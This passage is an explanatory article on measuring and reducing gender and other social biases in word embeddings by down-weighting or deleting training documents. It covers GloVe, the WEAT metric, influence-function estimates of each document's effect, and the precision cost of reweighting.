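# Reweighting biased training documents instead of deleting them

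## How training text gives a model its bias

Programs that process language learn from large collections of text, and they pick up the social associations in that text along with grammar and facts. A model trained on newspapers tends to link "he" to physics and "she" to poetry. Researchers call such a pattern a bias, and one way to weaken it is to change the text before training. The bluntest change is to delete the documents that add most to the bias. The alternative is to keep every document and give each one a *document weight*, a factor that multiplies its contribution to training. A weight of 0 has the same effect as deleting the document, a weight between 0 and 1 reduces its contribution, a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged, and a weight above 1 increases it.

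*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan et al., 2019) estimates how much each of 1.4 million New York Times articles strengthened the link between male words and science words. An obituary of Kaj Aage Strand, an astronomer at the U.S. Naval Observatory, ranked highest, and most of the other articles near the top also described the work of male scientists and engineers. Nothing suggests that the obituary is hostile or inaccurate, but it still strengthens the link between "he" and "science". Someone who wants to weaken that link can keep the obituary and accept its effect, delete it and lose whatever else it contains about astronomy, or keep it and let it count for less.

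### From counts to word vectors

Much of the research on this choice uses *word embeddings*. A word embedding is a table that gives each word a vector, a list of perhaps 50 to 300 numbers, learned from which words appear near each other. Words used in similar ways get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Larger neural networks now handle most language tasks, but Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, argue that embeddings remain useful where data or computing power is scarce and where people want to interpret the model. Embeddings also suit this subject because one can trace a single document's effect through the arithmetic.

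The embedding method, GloVe (Global Vectors), is based on the observation that ratios of co-occurrence carry meaning (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014). In a corpus of six billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam". For "gas" the ratio was 0.085, so it belongs with "steam". "Water" goes with both words and "fashion" with neither, and their ratios were close to 1 (1.36 and 0.96). These associations came from word counts alone, without any information about temperature, and counts can capture a fact about gender in newspapers just as well as a fact about ice.

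GloVe works in two steps. It first builds a *co-occurrence matrix*, $X$, a table with one row and one column for every word in the vocabulary. The entry $X_{ij}$ is a count of how often word $j$ appears near word $i$, discounted by distance, so a pair $d$ places apart adds $1/d$. In the phrase "he taught astronomy", "he" and "astronomy" are two places apart, so the phrase adds one half to their entry. Pennington and colleagues normally counted words up to ten places away on either side.

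The second step fits the vectors to the table. GloVe searches for the numbers that minimise this loss:

$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V} f(X_{ij})\,\bigl(w_i^{\top}u_j + b_i + c_j - \log X_{ij}\bigr)^2$$

Here $V$ is the number of words in the vocabulary, $w_i$ is the vector for word $i$, and $u_j$ is a second, "context" vector for word $j$, used when that word appears as a neighbour. The product $w_i^{\top}u_j$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The numbers $b_i$ and $c_j$ account for how common each word is. The bracket is the error, or the difference between what the vectors predict for a pair of words and the logarithm of the count. GloVe squares each error and adds them up.

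The factor $f$ decides how much each pair of words matters in that sum:

$$f(x) = \min\bigl((x/x_{\max})^{\alpha},\,1\bigr)$$

With the usual settings, $x_{\max}=100$ and $\alpha=0.75$, a pair with a count of 100 or more has full weight, a pair with a count of 1 has a weight of about 0.03, and a pair that never co-occurs drops out of the sum. The literature uses "weight" both for $f$, which applies to pairs of words, and for document weights, which are unrelated.

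An obituary can move "he" towards "astronomy" in two ways. Each time the two words appear close together, their shared entry grows. The vectors $w_{\text{he}}$ and $w_{\text{astronomy}}$ also become more alike when the two words have the same neighbours, even if they never appear together. An article that puts "he" near "telescope" and "observatory" can therefore strengthen the link without containing the word "astronomy". Brunet and colleagues found that some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in their test, only synonyms. A search of the corpus for sentences with both "he" and "science" would miss these articles.

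### Where a document weight enters

The co-occurrence matrix for a whole corpus is the sum of the matrices for its documents. If $X^{(k)}$ holds the counts from document $k$ alone, then $X = \sum_k X^{(k)}$, and deleting document $k$ leaves $X - X^{(k)}$. This additivity makes a document weight easy to apply. Write $\lambda_k$ for the weight of document $k$, and the matrix becomes

$$X_{\lambda} = \sum_{k} \lambda_k X^{(k)}$$

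after which training proceeds exactly as before.

Deleting or down-weighting a document can affect rare word pairs much more than common ones, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the entry for "he" and "astronomy" is 60 across the whole corpus, and one obituary supplies 1.5 of it. Deleting the obituary lowers the entry to 58.5, and giving it a weight of 0.5 lowers the entry to 59.25. GloVe fits the logarithm of the entry, which falls by only about 0.03 with deletion and 0.01 with the reduced weight. If the same obituary also supplies 1.5 of a rarer pair's entry of 3, deletion halves that entry and lowers its logarithm by 0.69, while a weight of 0.5 lowers the logarithm by 0.29.

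If the obituary is the only document in which two words co-occur, deleting it sets their entry to 0 and removes the pair from the loss. Any weight above 0, even 0.1, keeps the pair in the loss, with a lower target and a smaller $f$.

Practitioners already weight documents, though they don't call it that. When Carlson and colleagues trained new GloVe vectors on Wikipedia and Gigaword, a collection of newswire articles, Wikipedia had roughly doubled in length since the original 2014 vectors. They included Gigaword twice to restore the balance between the two sources, not to address social bias. Because counts add up, this is the same as giving each Gigaword document a weight of 2.

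Classifiers, which sort texts into categories, and language models, which predict the next word, have no co-occurrence matrix to rescale. Their training minimises an average of one loss per document, and the weight goes in front of that loss:

$$R_{\lambda}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \lambda_k\, L(z_k,\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the model, $z_k$ for document $k$, and $n$ for the number of documents. The loss $L(z_k,\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on document $k$, such as how poorly it predicts the words or how far its answer is from the correct label. Ordinary training sets every $\lambda_k$ to 1. Setting one of them to 0 removes that document's loss from the sum, so the model trains as if the document did not exist. GloVe applies the weight a step earlier, to the counts before taking the logarithm, which is why a weight of 0.5 had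 less than half the effect of deletion on the rare pair above.

Intermediate weights reduce a biased document's influence while keeping it in the training set. McGovern (2021), in *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings*, objected that methods for removing bias often shrink the training set. She proposed treating a biased document as a less reliable source instead, much as historians consider where a source comes from before they rely on it. The analogy is a little loose, because a historian discounts a source that may be wrong, whereas a low weight on the Strand obituary would reflect its effect on a statistic, however accurate the obituary is.

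### A number for the bias

Calling a document biased in this sense requires a *bias metric*, a formula that measures a particular bias in a trained model as a single number. The standard metric for word embeddings is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair one concept with another. WEAT uses the cosine between word vectors instead of reaction time.

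The test needs four lists of words. Two are *target* sets, $S$ and $T$, such as science words and arts words. The other two are *attribute* sets, $A$ and $B$, such as male words and female words. For each target word $c$, one computes how much closer it lies to $A$ than to $B$:

$$g(c) = \operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w_c,w_a) - \operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w_c,w_b)$$

The *WEAT effect size* is the difference between the averages of $g$ in the two target sets, divided by the sample standard deviation of $g$ over all the target words together:

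$$\text{effect size} = \frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{s\in S} g(s) - \operatorname*{mean}_{t\in T} g(t)}{\operatorname*{std\text{-}dev}_{c\in S\cup T} g(c)}$$

An invented example with two words in each target set is small enough to work by hand.

| Target word | Mean cosine with male words | Mean cosine with female words | $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| physics | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| chemistry | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
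| poetry | 0.35 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| dance | 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.15 |

The mean of $g$ is 0.15 for the science words and −0.10 for the arts words, a difference of 0.25. The mean of all four values is 0.025, and their squared distances from it sum to 0.0725. Dividing that sum by three (one less than the number of words) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.155. The effect size is 0.25 / 0.155, or about 1.61. An effect size of zero would mean that the science and arts words lean equally towards the male words, and a negative one would mean that the arts words lean further towards them.

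Dividing by the standard deviation limits the effect size to a maximum of 1.73 with four target words and 1.94 with sixteen. It also means the effect size can rise even when the gap between the groups shrinks. If "physics" in the example dropped from 0.20 to 0.10, the gap between science and arts would shrink from 0.25 to 0.20, but the effect size would rise slightly to 1.63 because the standard deviation would shrink by a larger proportion.

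Two versions of the test recur in the research on document weights:

- **Science/arts with male/female.** Each of the four sets has eight words. The science set includes "physics", "nasa" and "astronomy", the arts set "poetry", "shakespeare" and "dance", and the attribute sets hold words such as "he", "son", "she" and "daughter".
- **Instruments/weapons with pleasant/unpleasant.** Each set has 25 words, among them "cello" and "harp", "dagger" and "rifle", "love" and "sunrise", "murder" and "poison".

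In GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text, Caliskan and colleagues measured an effect size of 1.24 for science/arts and 1.53 for instruments/weapons. Psychologists conventionally consider 0.8 large, but the comparison is rough because the "subjects" here are words, not people.

The effect sizes depend heavily on the corpus. Brunet and colleagues trained GloVe separately on New York Times articles and on Simple English Wikipedia, a much smaller encyclopedia in plain language. For instruments/weapons, the effect size was 1.32 in the newspaper and 0.11 in the encyclopedia, the latter too small to tell apart from zero. For science/arts, it was 1.14 in the newspaper and 0.96 in the encyclopedia. The training settings also differed, so the text may not account for the whole gap. The scores vary even when the text and settings are identical. On the encyclopedia, the science/arts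 effect size had a standard deviation of 0.15 across training runs that differed only in their *seed*, the number that fixes a run's randomness.

Each effect size measures only one chosen association. The science/arts score depends on the vectors of 32 words. It could fall to zero while the model still linked women's names with family and men's with careers, another association that Caliskan and colleagues found in the same web-trained vectors. McGovern concedes that her own weighting method is similarly narrow, since it must be redone for every new set of words.

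The score also doesn't separate a harmful stereotype from a plain fact about the world. Caliskan and colleagues use "bias" in the broad sense common in machine learning, for any prior information a system brings to a task, and keep "stereotyped" for biases that come from parts of human culture known to lead to harmful behaviour. They found a correlation of 0.90 between the gender associations of 50 occupation names and the share of women in each job, according to US employment figures. Hardly anyone objects to the association measured by the instruments/weapons test, that musical instruments are more pleasant than weapons, and a model without it would have lost part of what the words mean.

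## Estimating how much each document adds to the bias

Before anyone can delete or down-weight the documents that add most to a bias, they need a score for each document. Brunet and colleagues use *differential bias*, which is the bias metric of a model trained on the whole corpus minus the metric of a model trained without the document:

$$\Delta_k B = B(w) - B(\tilde{w})$$

Here $B$ is the bias metric, $w$ is the set of word vectors trained on the full corpus, and $\tilde{w}$ is the set trained on the corpus without document $k$. A document with a positive score adds bias, so deleting it should lower the metric, while a document with a negative score reduces the bias. The definition also works for a paragraph or a group of documents, as long as the text removed is small relative to the corpus.

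### Why nobody retrains for every document

The definition suggests deleting one document, training again, comparing the two scores, then putting the document back and moving on to the next. But this requires a separate training run for every document. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2023) trained GloVe on English Wikipedia with a four-core desktop computer. Each pass through the data took about half an hour, so the 100 passes for one model took about two days. Even if better hardware cut a run to one hour, scoring all 1,412,846 New York Times articles would take 161 years of computing.

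Random variation between training runs also makes a single article's effect hard to measure. Training runs on the same newspaper text with different seeds gave science/arts effect sizes with a standard deviation of 0.124. The top-ranked article, the Strand obituary, has an estimated differential bias of 0.38. That figure is apparently a percentage of the baseline effect size of 1.14, the unit Brunet and colleagues use in their charts, which would make the estimated change about 0.004. The seed noise is nearly thirty times as large. Detecting the obituary's effect at two standard errors would take roughly 6,500 runs with it and another 6,500 without it, and most articles have a far smaller effect. Fixing the seed doesn't solve this in practice, because many embedding programs give exactly repeatable results only on a single processor thread, which makes training very slow.

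### The influence function

An *influence function* replaces the second training run with a calculation that estimates how the finished model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning. The derivation takes four steps.

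Start with a model that minimises an average loss over $n$ examples, $R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k L(z_k,\theta)$, and call the trained parameters $\hat\theta$. **Perturb one weight** by adding a small extra amount $\varepsilon$ of example $k$'s loss. The new best parameters are

$$\hat\theta_{\varepsilon} = \arg\min_{\theta}\,\bigl\{R(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z_k,\theta)\bigr\}$$

Giving document $k$ a weight of $\lambda_k$ corresponds to $\varepsilon = (\lambda_k - 1)/n$. A weight of 1 gives $\varepsilon = 0$ and changes nothing, while a weight of 0 deletes the document and gives $\varepsilon = -1/n$.

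At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so the new parameters satisfy

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_{\varepsilon}) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z_k,\hat\theta_{\varepsilon}) = 0$$

The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each parameter. This equation contains the unknown $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$, but for a small $\varepsilon$ the new parameters lie close to the old ones. One can therefore **expand the condition to first order** around $\hat\theta$. With $\delta = \hat\theta_\varepsilon - \hat\theta$ for the change in parameters, the expansion is

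$$\nabla R(\hat\theta) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z_k,\hat\theta) + \bigl[H + \varepsilon \nabla^2 L(z_k,\hat\theta)\bigr]\,\delta \approx 0$$

The matrix $H$ is the *Hessian* of the average loss, the table of its second derivatives. It records how sharply the loss curves as the parameters move away from $\hat\theta$. Two terms now drop out. The first, $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$, is zero because the original model was already at its minimum. The product of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ is negligible because both are small. **Solving for the change** leaves

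$$\delta \approx -\varepsilon\, H^{-1} \nabla L(z_k,\hat\theta)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which the example pushes the model's parameters, and the inverse Hessian determines how far they move. Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as the "resistance" of the other training examples, so an example moves the model furthest in directions that the rest of the data constrains only weakly.

What matters here is the bias, and the **chain rule** converts a change in parameters into a change in the metric. Multiply $\delta$ by the slope of the bias metric, $\nabla B(\hat\theta)$, and set $\varepsilon$ to $-1/n$ for deletion. Differential bias subtracts the metric without the document from the metric with it, so the sign flips, and the estimate is

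$$\Delta_k B \approx -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla B(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z_k,\hat\theta)$$

Only the last factor depends on the document, so one can compute $\nabla B(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}$ once and multiply it by each document's gradient. A single trained model is therefore enough to score a whole corpus. The formula is linear in $\varepsilon$, so it predicts that giving a document a weight of 0.5 has half the effect of deleting it.

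A model with one parameter shows how the formula works and where it errs. The model learns the average of 1, 2, 3 and 10, with a loss of $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$ for each number $x$. Training gives $\hat\theta = 4$, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient for 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$, so the formula predicts that deleting 10 will change the average by $-6/4 = -1.5$, to 2.5. The true average of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. The predicted change has the right sign but is a quarter too small, because the Hessian still includes the deleted number's contribution. With a million numbers, the shortfall would be one part in a million.

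### A version small enough for GloVe

This method doesn't apply directly to GloVe, because GloVe's loss sums errors over the rows of the co-occurrence matrix, one per word, rather than over documents. Brunet and colleagues therefore treat each row as a training example. Deleting document $k$ replaces each row $X_i$ with $\tilde{X}_i$, the same row without the document's counts. This is equivalent to removing the old row and adding the new one, so they apply the influence formula twice, with opposite signs.

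The bigger obstacle is the size of the Hessian. The New York Times model has 213,687 words, each with a 200-number word vector, a 200-number context vector and two offsets. That makes about 86 million parameters, so the Hessian would have about 86 million rows and as many columns. Koh and Liang approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and a vector without constructing the matrix. The running time of their method grows with the number of examples times the number of parameters, and Brunet and colleagues found that it would still be too slow.

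Their solution is to hold the context vectors $u_j$ and the offsets $b_i$ and $c_j$ fixed at their trained values and let only the word vectors $w_i$ respond to a deletion. Row $i$ of the loss then depends on $w_i$ and on no other word vector. Every second derivative that links two different words is zero, and the huge Hessian splits into one small block per word:

$$H_i = \sum_{j} 2 f(X_{ij})\, u_j u_j^{\top}$$

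For the newspaper each block is 200 by 200, which a computer inverts almost instantly. The gradient of row $i$'s loss is

$$G_i(X_i) = \sum_{j} 2 f(X_{ij})\bigl(w_i^{\top}u_j + b_i + c_j - \log X_{ij}\bigr)\,u_j$$

and the estimated new vector for word $i$ is

$$\tilde{w}_i \approx w_i - H_i^{-1}\bigl[G_i(\tilde{X}_i) - G_i(X_i)\bigr]$$

The bracket measures how much worse the current vector fits the new counts than the old ones, and the inverse block converts that difference into a change in the vector. With everything else fixed, the row's loss is exactly quadratic in $w_i$. If the vector starts at the minimum of that loss, the only approximation is computing $H_i$ from the old counts instead of the new ones. The old and new blocks are nearly the same for a common word but can differ more for a rare one.

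The full procedure is short:

1. Train GloVe once on the whole corpus and keep the word vectors, context vectors and offsets.
2. Take a document, count its co-occurrences and subtract them from the full matrix.
3. For each word in the document that also belongs to one of the four WEAT word sets, compute the new vector $\tilde{w}_i$. Leave all other vectors alone.
4. Recompute the effect size with the new vectors and subtract it from the original effect size. The difference is the document's estimated differential bias.
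5. Restore the matrix and go on to the next document.

The third step saves most of the computation. For science/arts, the procedure updates at most 32 vectors per document, whatever the document's length. A document with none of the 32 test words scores exactly zero, but a single test word, such as "he", can be enough for a high score. Step 4 also recomputes the effect size in full instead of using the chain rule's linear approximation, so the estimate accounts for the metric's curvature.

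The linear version has a use of its own. Brunet and colleagues define the *bias gradient* as the slope of the bias metric with respect to every entry of the co-occurrence matrix:

$$\nabla_X B = \nabla_w B\;\nabla_X w$$

The gradient has one entry for each pair of words and shows which co-occurrences would raise the bias fastest. Under the same simplification, nearly all entries are zero because only the rows of the WEAT words affect the metric. Multiplying the gradient by document $k$'s counts, entry by entry, and summing gives another estimate of the document's differential bias. The gradient is undefined where a count is zero, because the logarithm has no slope there. This doesn't matter when removing text, since deletion can't change a zero, but the gradient can't be used to predict the effect of adding text in which two words co-occur for the first time.

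Holding the context vectors fixed is a simplification. When a deletion changes the neighbours of "he", retraining would alter both its word vector and its context vector, but the estimate changes only the word vector. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2024) relies on the same assumption to calculate how uncertain each GloVe vector is, and it lists the uncertainty in the context vectors among the things its method leaves out. A block has a proper inverse only if the word has at least as many different neighbours as its vector has numbers. In the New York Times corpus, Vallebueno and colleagues could therefore compute uncertainties for 96% of words with 50-number vectors but for only 36% with 300-number vectors. Anyone scoring documents for a test that includes rare words should check this condition first, and shorter vectors are the easiest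 remedy.

### How the predictions compared with retraining

Brunet and colleagues tested the method on two corpora of very different sizes. The last two rows of the table give the squared correlation ($r^2$) between the bias they predicted after a deletion and the bias they measured after retraining. A value of 1 would mean that plotting predicted against measured bias gives a straight line.

| | Simple English Wikipedia | New York Times |
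|---|---|---|
| Documents | 29,344 | 1,412,846 |
| Words of text | 17 million | 976 million |
| Vocabulary | 44,806 | 213,687 |
| Numbers per word vector | 75 | 200 |
| Passes through the data | 300 | 150 |
| $r^2$, science/arts | 0.986 | 0.995 |
| $r^2$, instruments/weapons | 0.993 | 0.997 |

For each corpus, they trained ten baseline embeddings with different seeds, scored every document with each embedding, and averaged each document's scores. The great majority of documents scored close to zero. They deleted documents in sets because noise from the random seeds would hide the effect of deleting just one. Some sets held the highest-scoring documents and others held the lowest-scoring. The sets ranged from 10 to 1,000 documents for the encyclopedia and from 100 to 10,000 for the newspaper. After each deletion, they trained five new embeddings and compared their average bias with the prediction.

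Deleting the targeted sets changed the bias by a statistically significant amount in 38 of 40 cases. The two exceptions were among the smallest sets, with ten documents each. Deleting randomly chosen sets produced a significant change in only two of 36 cases, about what chance alone would produce at the 5% level. The effect therefore came from which documents were deleted, and shrinking the corpus made little difference on its own.

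The correlations are a little less impressive than they look. Each one is based on ten sets, and the sets overlap, since the top 10 documents are also part of the top 30. The sets also come from the two extremes of the ranking, where the effects are large and easy to put in order. The predicted sizes can be wrong even when the correlation is high. When a deletion was big enough to reverse the bias, the method underestimated the change, although it still put the sets in the right order. The test supports using the scores to find the most influential groups of documents, but it is much weaker evidence that document number 5,000 in the ranking matters more than number 6,000.

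Brunet and colleagues also tested whether a simpler method, based on word counts, would find the same documents. It uses positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI), which measures how much more often two words appear together than chance would predict and replaces negative values with zero. One can compute the WEAT effect size directly from a PPMI table, without training an embedding, and see how it changes after removing a document's counts. Effect sizes from PPMI and GloVe on the newspaper agreed fairly well, with an $r^2$ of 0.725 across 2,000 random word sets. The next table shows how the science/arts bias in Simple English Wikipedia changed when they deleted the top documents from each ranking. The percentages are averages over ten retrained embeddings, and the last column converts the influence result into an effect size, starting from the baseline of 0.957.

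| Documents deleted | Share of corpus | Change, count-based ranking | Change, influence ranking | Effect size after influence-based deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03% | −4% | −40% | 0.57 |
| 30 | 0.10% | −23% | −57% | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.34% | −50% | −147% | −0.45 |
| 300 | 1.02% | −67% | −187% | −0.83 |

A change of −100% would bring the effect size to zero, and beyond that the bias reverses. Deleting 300 documents left a bias almost as strong as the original, in the opposite direction. Someone aiming for zero would have to stop between 30 and 100 documents, and the table alone doesn't show where. Reversing the bias took an even smaller share of the newspaper's articles, 1,000 or 0.07%. Deletion removes a document entirely or not at all, so it gives coarse control when a few documents matter this much. Scaling a document's counts by its estimated bias is one way to get finer control.

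Deleting 300 documents chosen by the count-based ranking reduced the bias only slightly more than deleting 30 chosen by the influence ranking. Deleting the ten documents ranked as restraining the bias most raised it by 32% with the influence ranking, but left it practically unchanged with the count-based ranking.

### Do the same documents matter to another model?

The scores come from GloVe's own equations, so they might reflect quirks of GloVe more than properties of the text. To test this, Brunet and colleagues trained word2vec on the newspaper corpus after deleting the same sets of articles they had chosen for GloVe. Word2vec is another embedding method, and the version they used learns by predicting a word from its neighbours. Deleting the 10,000 articles with the highest scores, less than 1% of the corpus, reduced word2vec's science/arts effect size from 1.35 to 0.11. The scores clearly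 carried over to a model that wasn't used to produce them, although the effect was weaker than in GloVe, where deleting a tenth as many articles had reversed the bias.

The deletions had no noticeable effect on either model's score on the standard analogy test, which asks for completions of comparisons such as "Madrid is to Spain as Paris is to ...". The original GloVe model trained on the encyclopedia got 35% right, and the one trained on the newspaper got 54%. The unchanged scores suggest that the general quality of the vectors held up, but they are weak evidence about the loss of what the deleted articles contained, because few of the questions would depend on those articles.

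A second bias metric also changed as expected. It measures where each science or arts word falls along a line from female to male words in the vector space. Deleting the 10,000 articles that added the most bias shifted the words one way along the line, and deleting the 10,000 that reduced it the most shifted them the other way. This is weaker support than the word2vec result because Brunet and colleagues built the line from the same male and female words that the WEAT uses.

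Later work has used such estimates to strengthen helpful examples as well as to remove harmful ones. *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations* (2020) describes an experiment that sorted training examples by whether they amplify or reduce a WEAT bias. Further training then undid the effect of the amplifying examples or reinforced the reducing ones, and the effect sizes moved towards zero.

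### Which articles ranked highest

Brunet and colleagues list the 50 newspaper articles with the largest effects on the science/arts bias, 25 in each direction. Many of the articles that add bias resemble the Strand obituary. "Fred Gillett, 64; Studied Infrared Astronomy" and "Robert Harrington, 50, Astronomer in Capital" both rank in the top five. Another is a report on 60 new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all of them men.

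At the other end, "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" reduces the bias more than any article but one. It describes how women in astronomy get less pay and recognition than men, but the embedding reflects only that words for women appear near the vocabulary of astronomy. Deleting articles because they discuss discrimination could therefore easily raise the measured bias. The article ranked just above it, "Hormone Therapy Study Finds Risk for Some", is about medicine, as are several others on estrogen. These probably reduce the bias in a similar way, by placing words for women near the vocabulary of scientific research.

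When Brunet and colleagues read the 50 articles, most of the rankings made sense to them, but some didn't. "The Guide", a list of events on Long Island, adds to the bias even though it mentions an astronomy evening hosted by a women's science group. Two or three articles seemed to have nothing to do with gender or science. A ranking like this is therefore a poor substitute for reading the documents, especially for anyone who plans to publicly call them biased.

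The word "astronomy" or "astronomer" appears in 13 of the 50 headlines, though "astronomy" is only one of eight science words in the test. Brunet and colleagues noticed that a large share of the top articles either dealt with astronomy or contained the word "hers". "Astronomy" and "hers" are the rarest words in their respective sets. Across the test words, rare words shifted most in relative position after the deletions, and the logarithm of a word's frequency correlated strongly with the size of its shift ($r^2 = 0.828$).

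The reason lies in the block $H_i$, which sums the evidence that determines a word's vector. A common word has thousands of well-filled entries in its row, so its block is large and one article barely moves its vector. A rare word has few entries, most of them small, and one article can supply a noticeable part of them. Vallebueno and colleagues use the inverse of essentially the same block to measure uncertainty in a word's position. In a corpus of twentieth-century American English, they found that this uncertainty fell smoothly with word frequency. The positions of "she" and "large" were well determined, while those of "rigs" and "illumination" were much less so.

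The WEAT then weights rare and common words equally, because it takes a plain average over each set. In the Wikipedia text that Valentini and colleagues used, "her" appears 3,720,408 times and "hers" 5,706 times, a ratio of about 650 to 1, yet each contributes one eighth of the female average. A few articles containing "hers" can therefore move the score about as much as a change in how the whole newspaper uses "her".

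When 0.07% of the articles reverse the effect size, part of the reversal may come from a few poorly constrained vectors moving a lot while most of the vocabulary stays in place. The success with word2vec doesn't rule this out, because Brunet and colleagues measured it with the same word lists. They note that someone could exploit this weakness to manipulate a WEAT score with a few well-chosen documents. It would be sensible to repeat the scoring without the rarest word in each set and check whether the same documents still rank highest.

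Word frequency can also distort the metric. Valentini and colleagues shuffled all the words of Wikipedia at random, which destroys every real association but keeps each word's frequency. GloVe trained on the shuffled text still placed frequent words closer to the male words and infrequent ones closer to the female words. An effect size can therefore partly reflect how common the target words are, and a document's differential bias will include that artefact too.

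### What the estimate assumes

The influence formula is a first-order approximation, so it should work best for small changes. Deleting one article from 1.4 million is a small change, but deleting thousands chosen because they all push the same way is a larger one. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested much larger deletions in simple classifiers. On each of five datasets, they formed 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples, predicted the effect of deleting each group, and then retrained without it. Predicted and actual effects ranked the groups in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. The predicted sizes were often far off, and usually too small, as in the example with four numbers. They also constructed cases in which predicted and actual effects are not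 closely related, so the good rankings depend partly on the datasets and are not mathematically guaranteed.

The derivation also assumes that training has reached the minimum of the loss and that there is only one minimum. Real training stops earlier, and a neural network's loss has many low points. Koh and Liang tried the method on a small image-recognition network that hadn't finished converging after 500,000 steps. After they added a correction to make the Hessian usable, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86. The GloVe version is partly protected because it subtracts the old gradient $G_i(X_i)$ from the new one, which cancels any slope left over from unfinished training. Averaging the scores over ten seeds also helps, since each run settles in a somewhat different place. Language models depart much further from these assumptions, and the tests on them show how accurate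 the method remains.

Anyone who ranks documents one at a time and deletes the top thousand is assuming that their effects nearly add up. In GloVe they don't add up exactly, because of the logarithm and the factor $f$. Brunet and colleagues made their predictions by subtracting the counts of the whole set at once and computing a single estimate, but they found that summing the individual scores gave nearly the same answer.

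Du, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Gender Bias in Knowledge Base Embeddings*, found something similar in a database of facts such as "Marie Curie, profession, chemist". They scored each fact by its influence on the gender bias of an occupation, then deleted between 500 and 5,000 of the highest-scoring facts and retrained. For every occupation, the summed scores correlated above 0.95 with the measured changes in bias. Facts about people with many entries in the database had little influence, much as the vectors of common words barely move in GloVe.

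Near-duplicates are the most likely exception. Suppose ten newspapers run the same agency story, and the ten copies supply the entire count for a rare pair of words. Deleting one copy lowers the logarithm of the count by about 0.105, so ten such changes add up to about 1.05. But deleting all ten copies removes the pair from the loss, which the sum of the separate scores would not predict. The definition of differential bias allows the copies to be scored together as one document, which avoids the problem.

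## What deleting documents costs

Once every document has a score, the simplest next step is to delete the highest-scoring ones and train again. McGovern objected to this because it shrinks the training set. Having less data can make estimates less precise. The model can also lose capability if it learned something useful from the deleted documents, and the training set can lose coverage if the deleted text is mostly by or about one group of people. These losses should be measured separately, because a deletion that hardly affects precision can still seriously reduce coverage.

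### Precision

Survey statisticians often count some respondents more heavily than others. They measure the resulting loss of precision by the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same statistical precision as the weighted set. For $n$ documents with weights $\lambda_k$, it is

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{n} \lambda_k\bigr)^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} \lambda_k^2}$$

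*On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) credits the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965. If independent observations each have variance $\sigma^2$, their average with weights $\lambda_k$ has variance $\sigma^2 \sum \lambda_k^2 / (\sum \lambda_k)^2$, while a plain average of $m$ observations has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting these variances equal and solving for $m$ gives Kish's formula.

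Take a corpus of 1,000 documents. Deleting 100 of them leaves 900 weights of 1, so the effective sample size is $900^2/900 = 900$, or 90% of the original. Halving the weight of the same 100 documents gives $950^2/925$, or about 976, which is 97.6%. Other choices turn out less favourably for weighting:

| Change to a corpus of 1,000 documents | Sum of weights | Sum of squared weights | Effective sample size |
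|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 100 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Give 100 a weight of 0.1 | 910 | 901 | 919 |
| Give 100 a weight of 0.5 | 950 | 925 | 976 |
| Give 500 a weight of 0.5 | 750 | 625 | 900 |
| Give 100 a weight of 3 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 800 |

Giving a document a weight of 0.1 preserves little more precision than deleting it. Halving the weight of half the corpus loses as much precision as deleting a tenth of the corpus, and tripling the weight of a tenth loses twice as much. Reweighting can therefore lose more precision than deleting a few documents, even though it keeps them all.

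Standard errors are proportional to the inverse square root of the effective sample size. Deleting a tenth of the documents raises them by about 5%, while halving the weight of that tenth raises them by about 1%. Deleting one document in a hundred raises them by half a percent. For deletions as small as those of Brunet and colleagues, estimates from the whole corpus lose almost no precision.

*balance* (2023), which describes a software package for weighting survey samples, notes that the formula for effective sample size assumes the weights are unrelated to the outcome. Weights based on bias scores break that assumption by design, so the effective sample size only roughly measures how much data remains and can't predict the error in the bias metric. It also reflects only how uneven the weights are. *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) points out that multiplying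 all the weights by the same constant leaves it unchanged.

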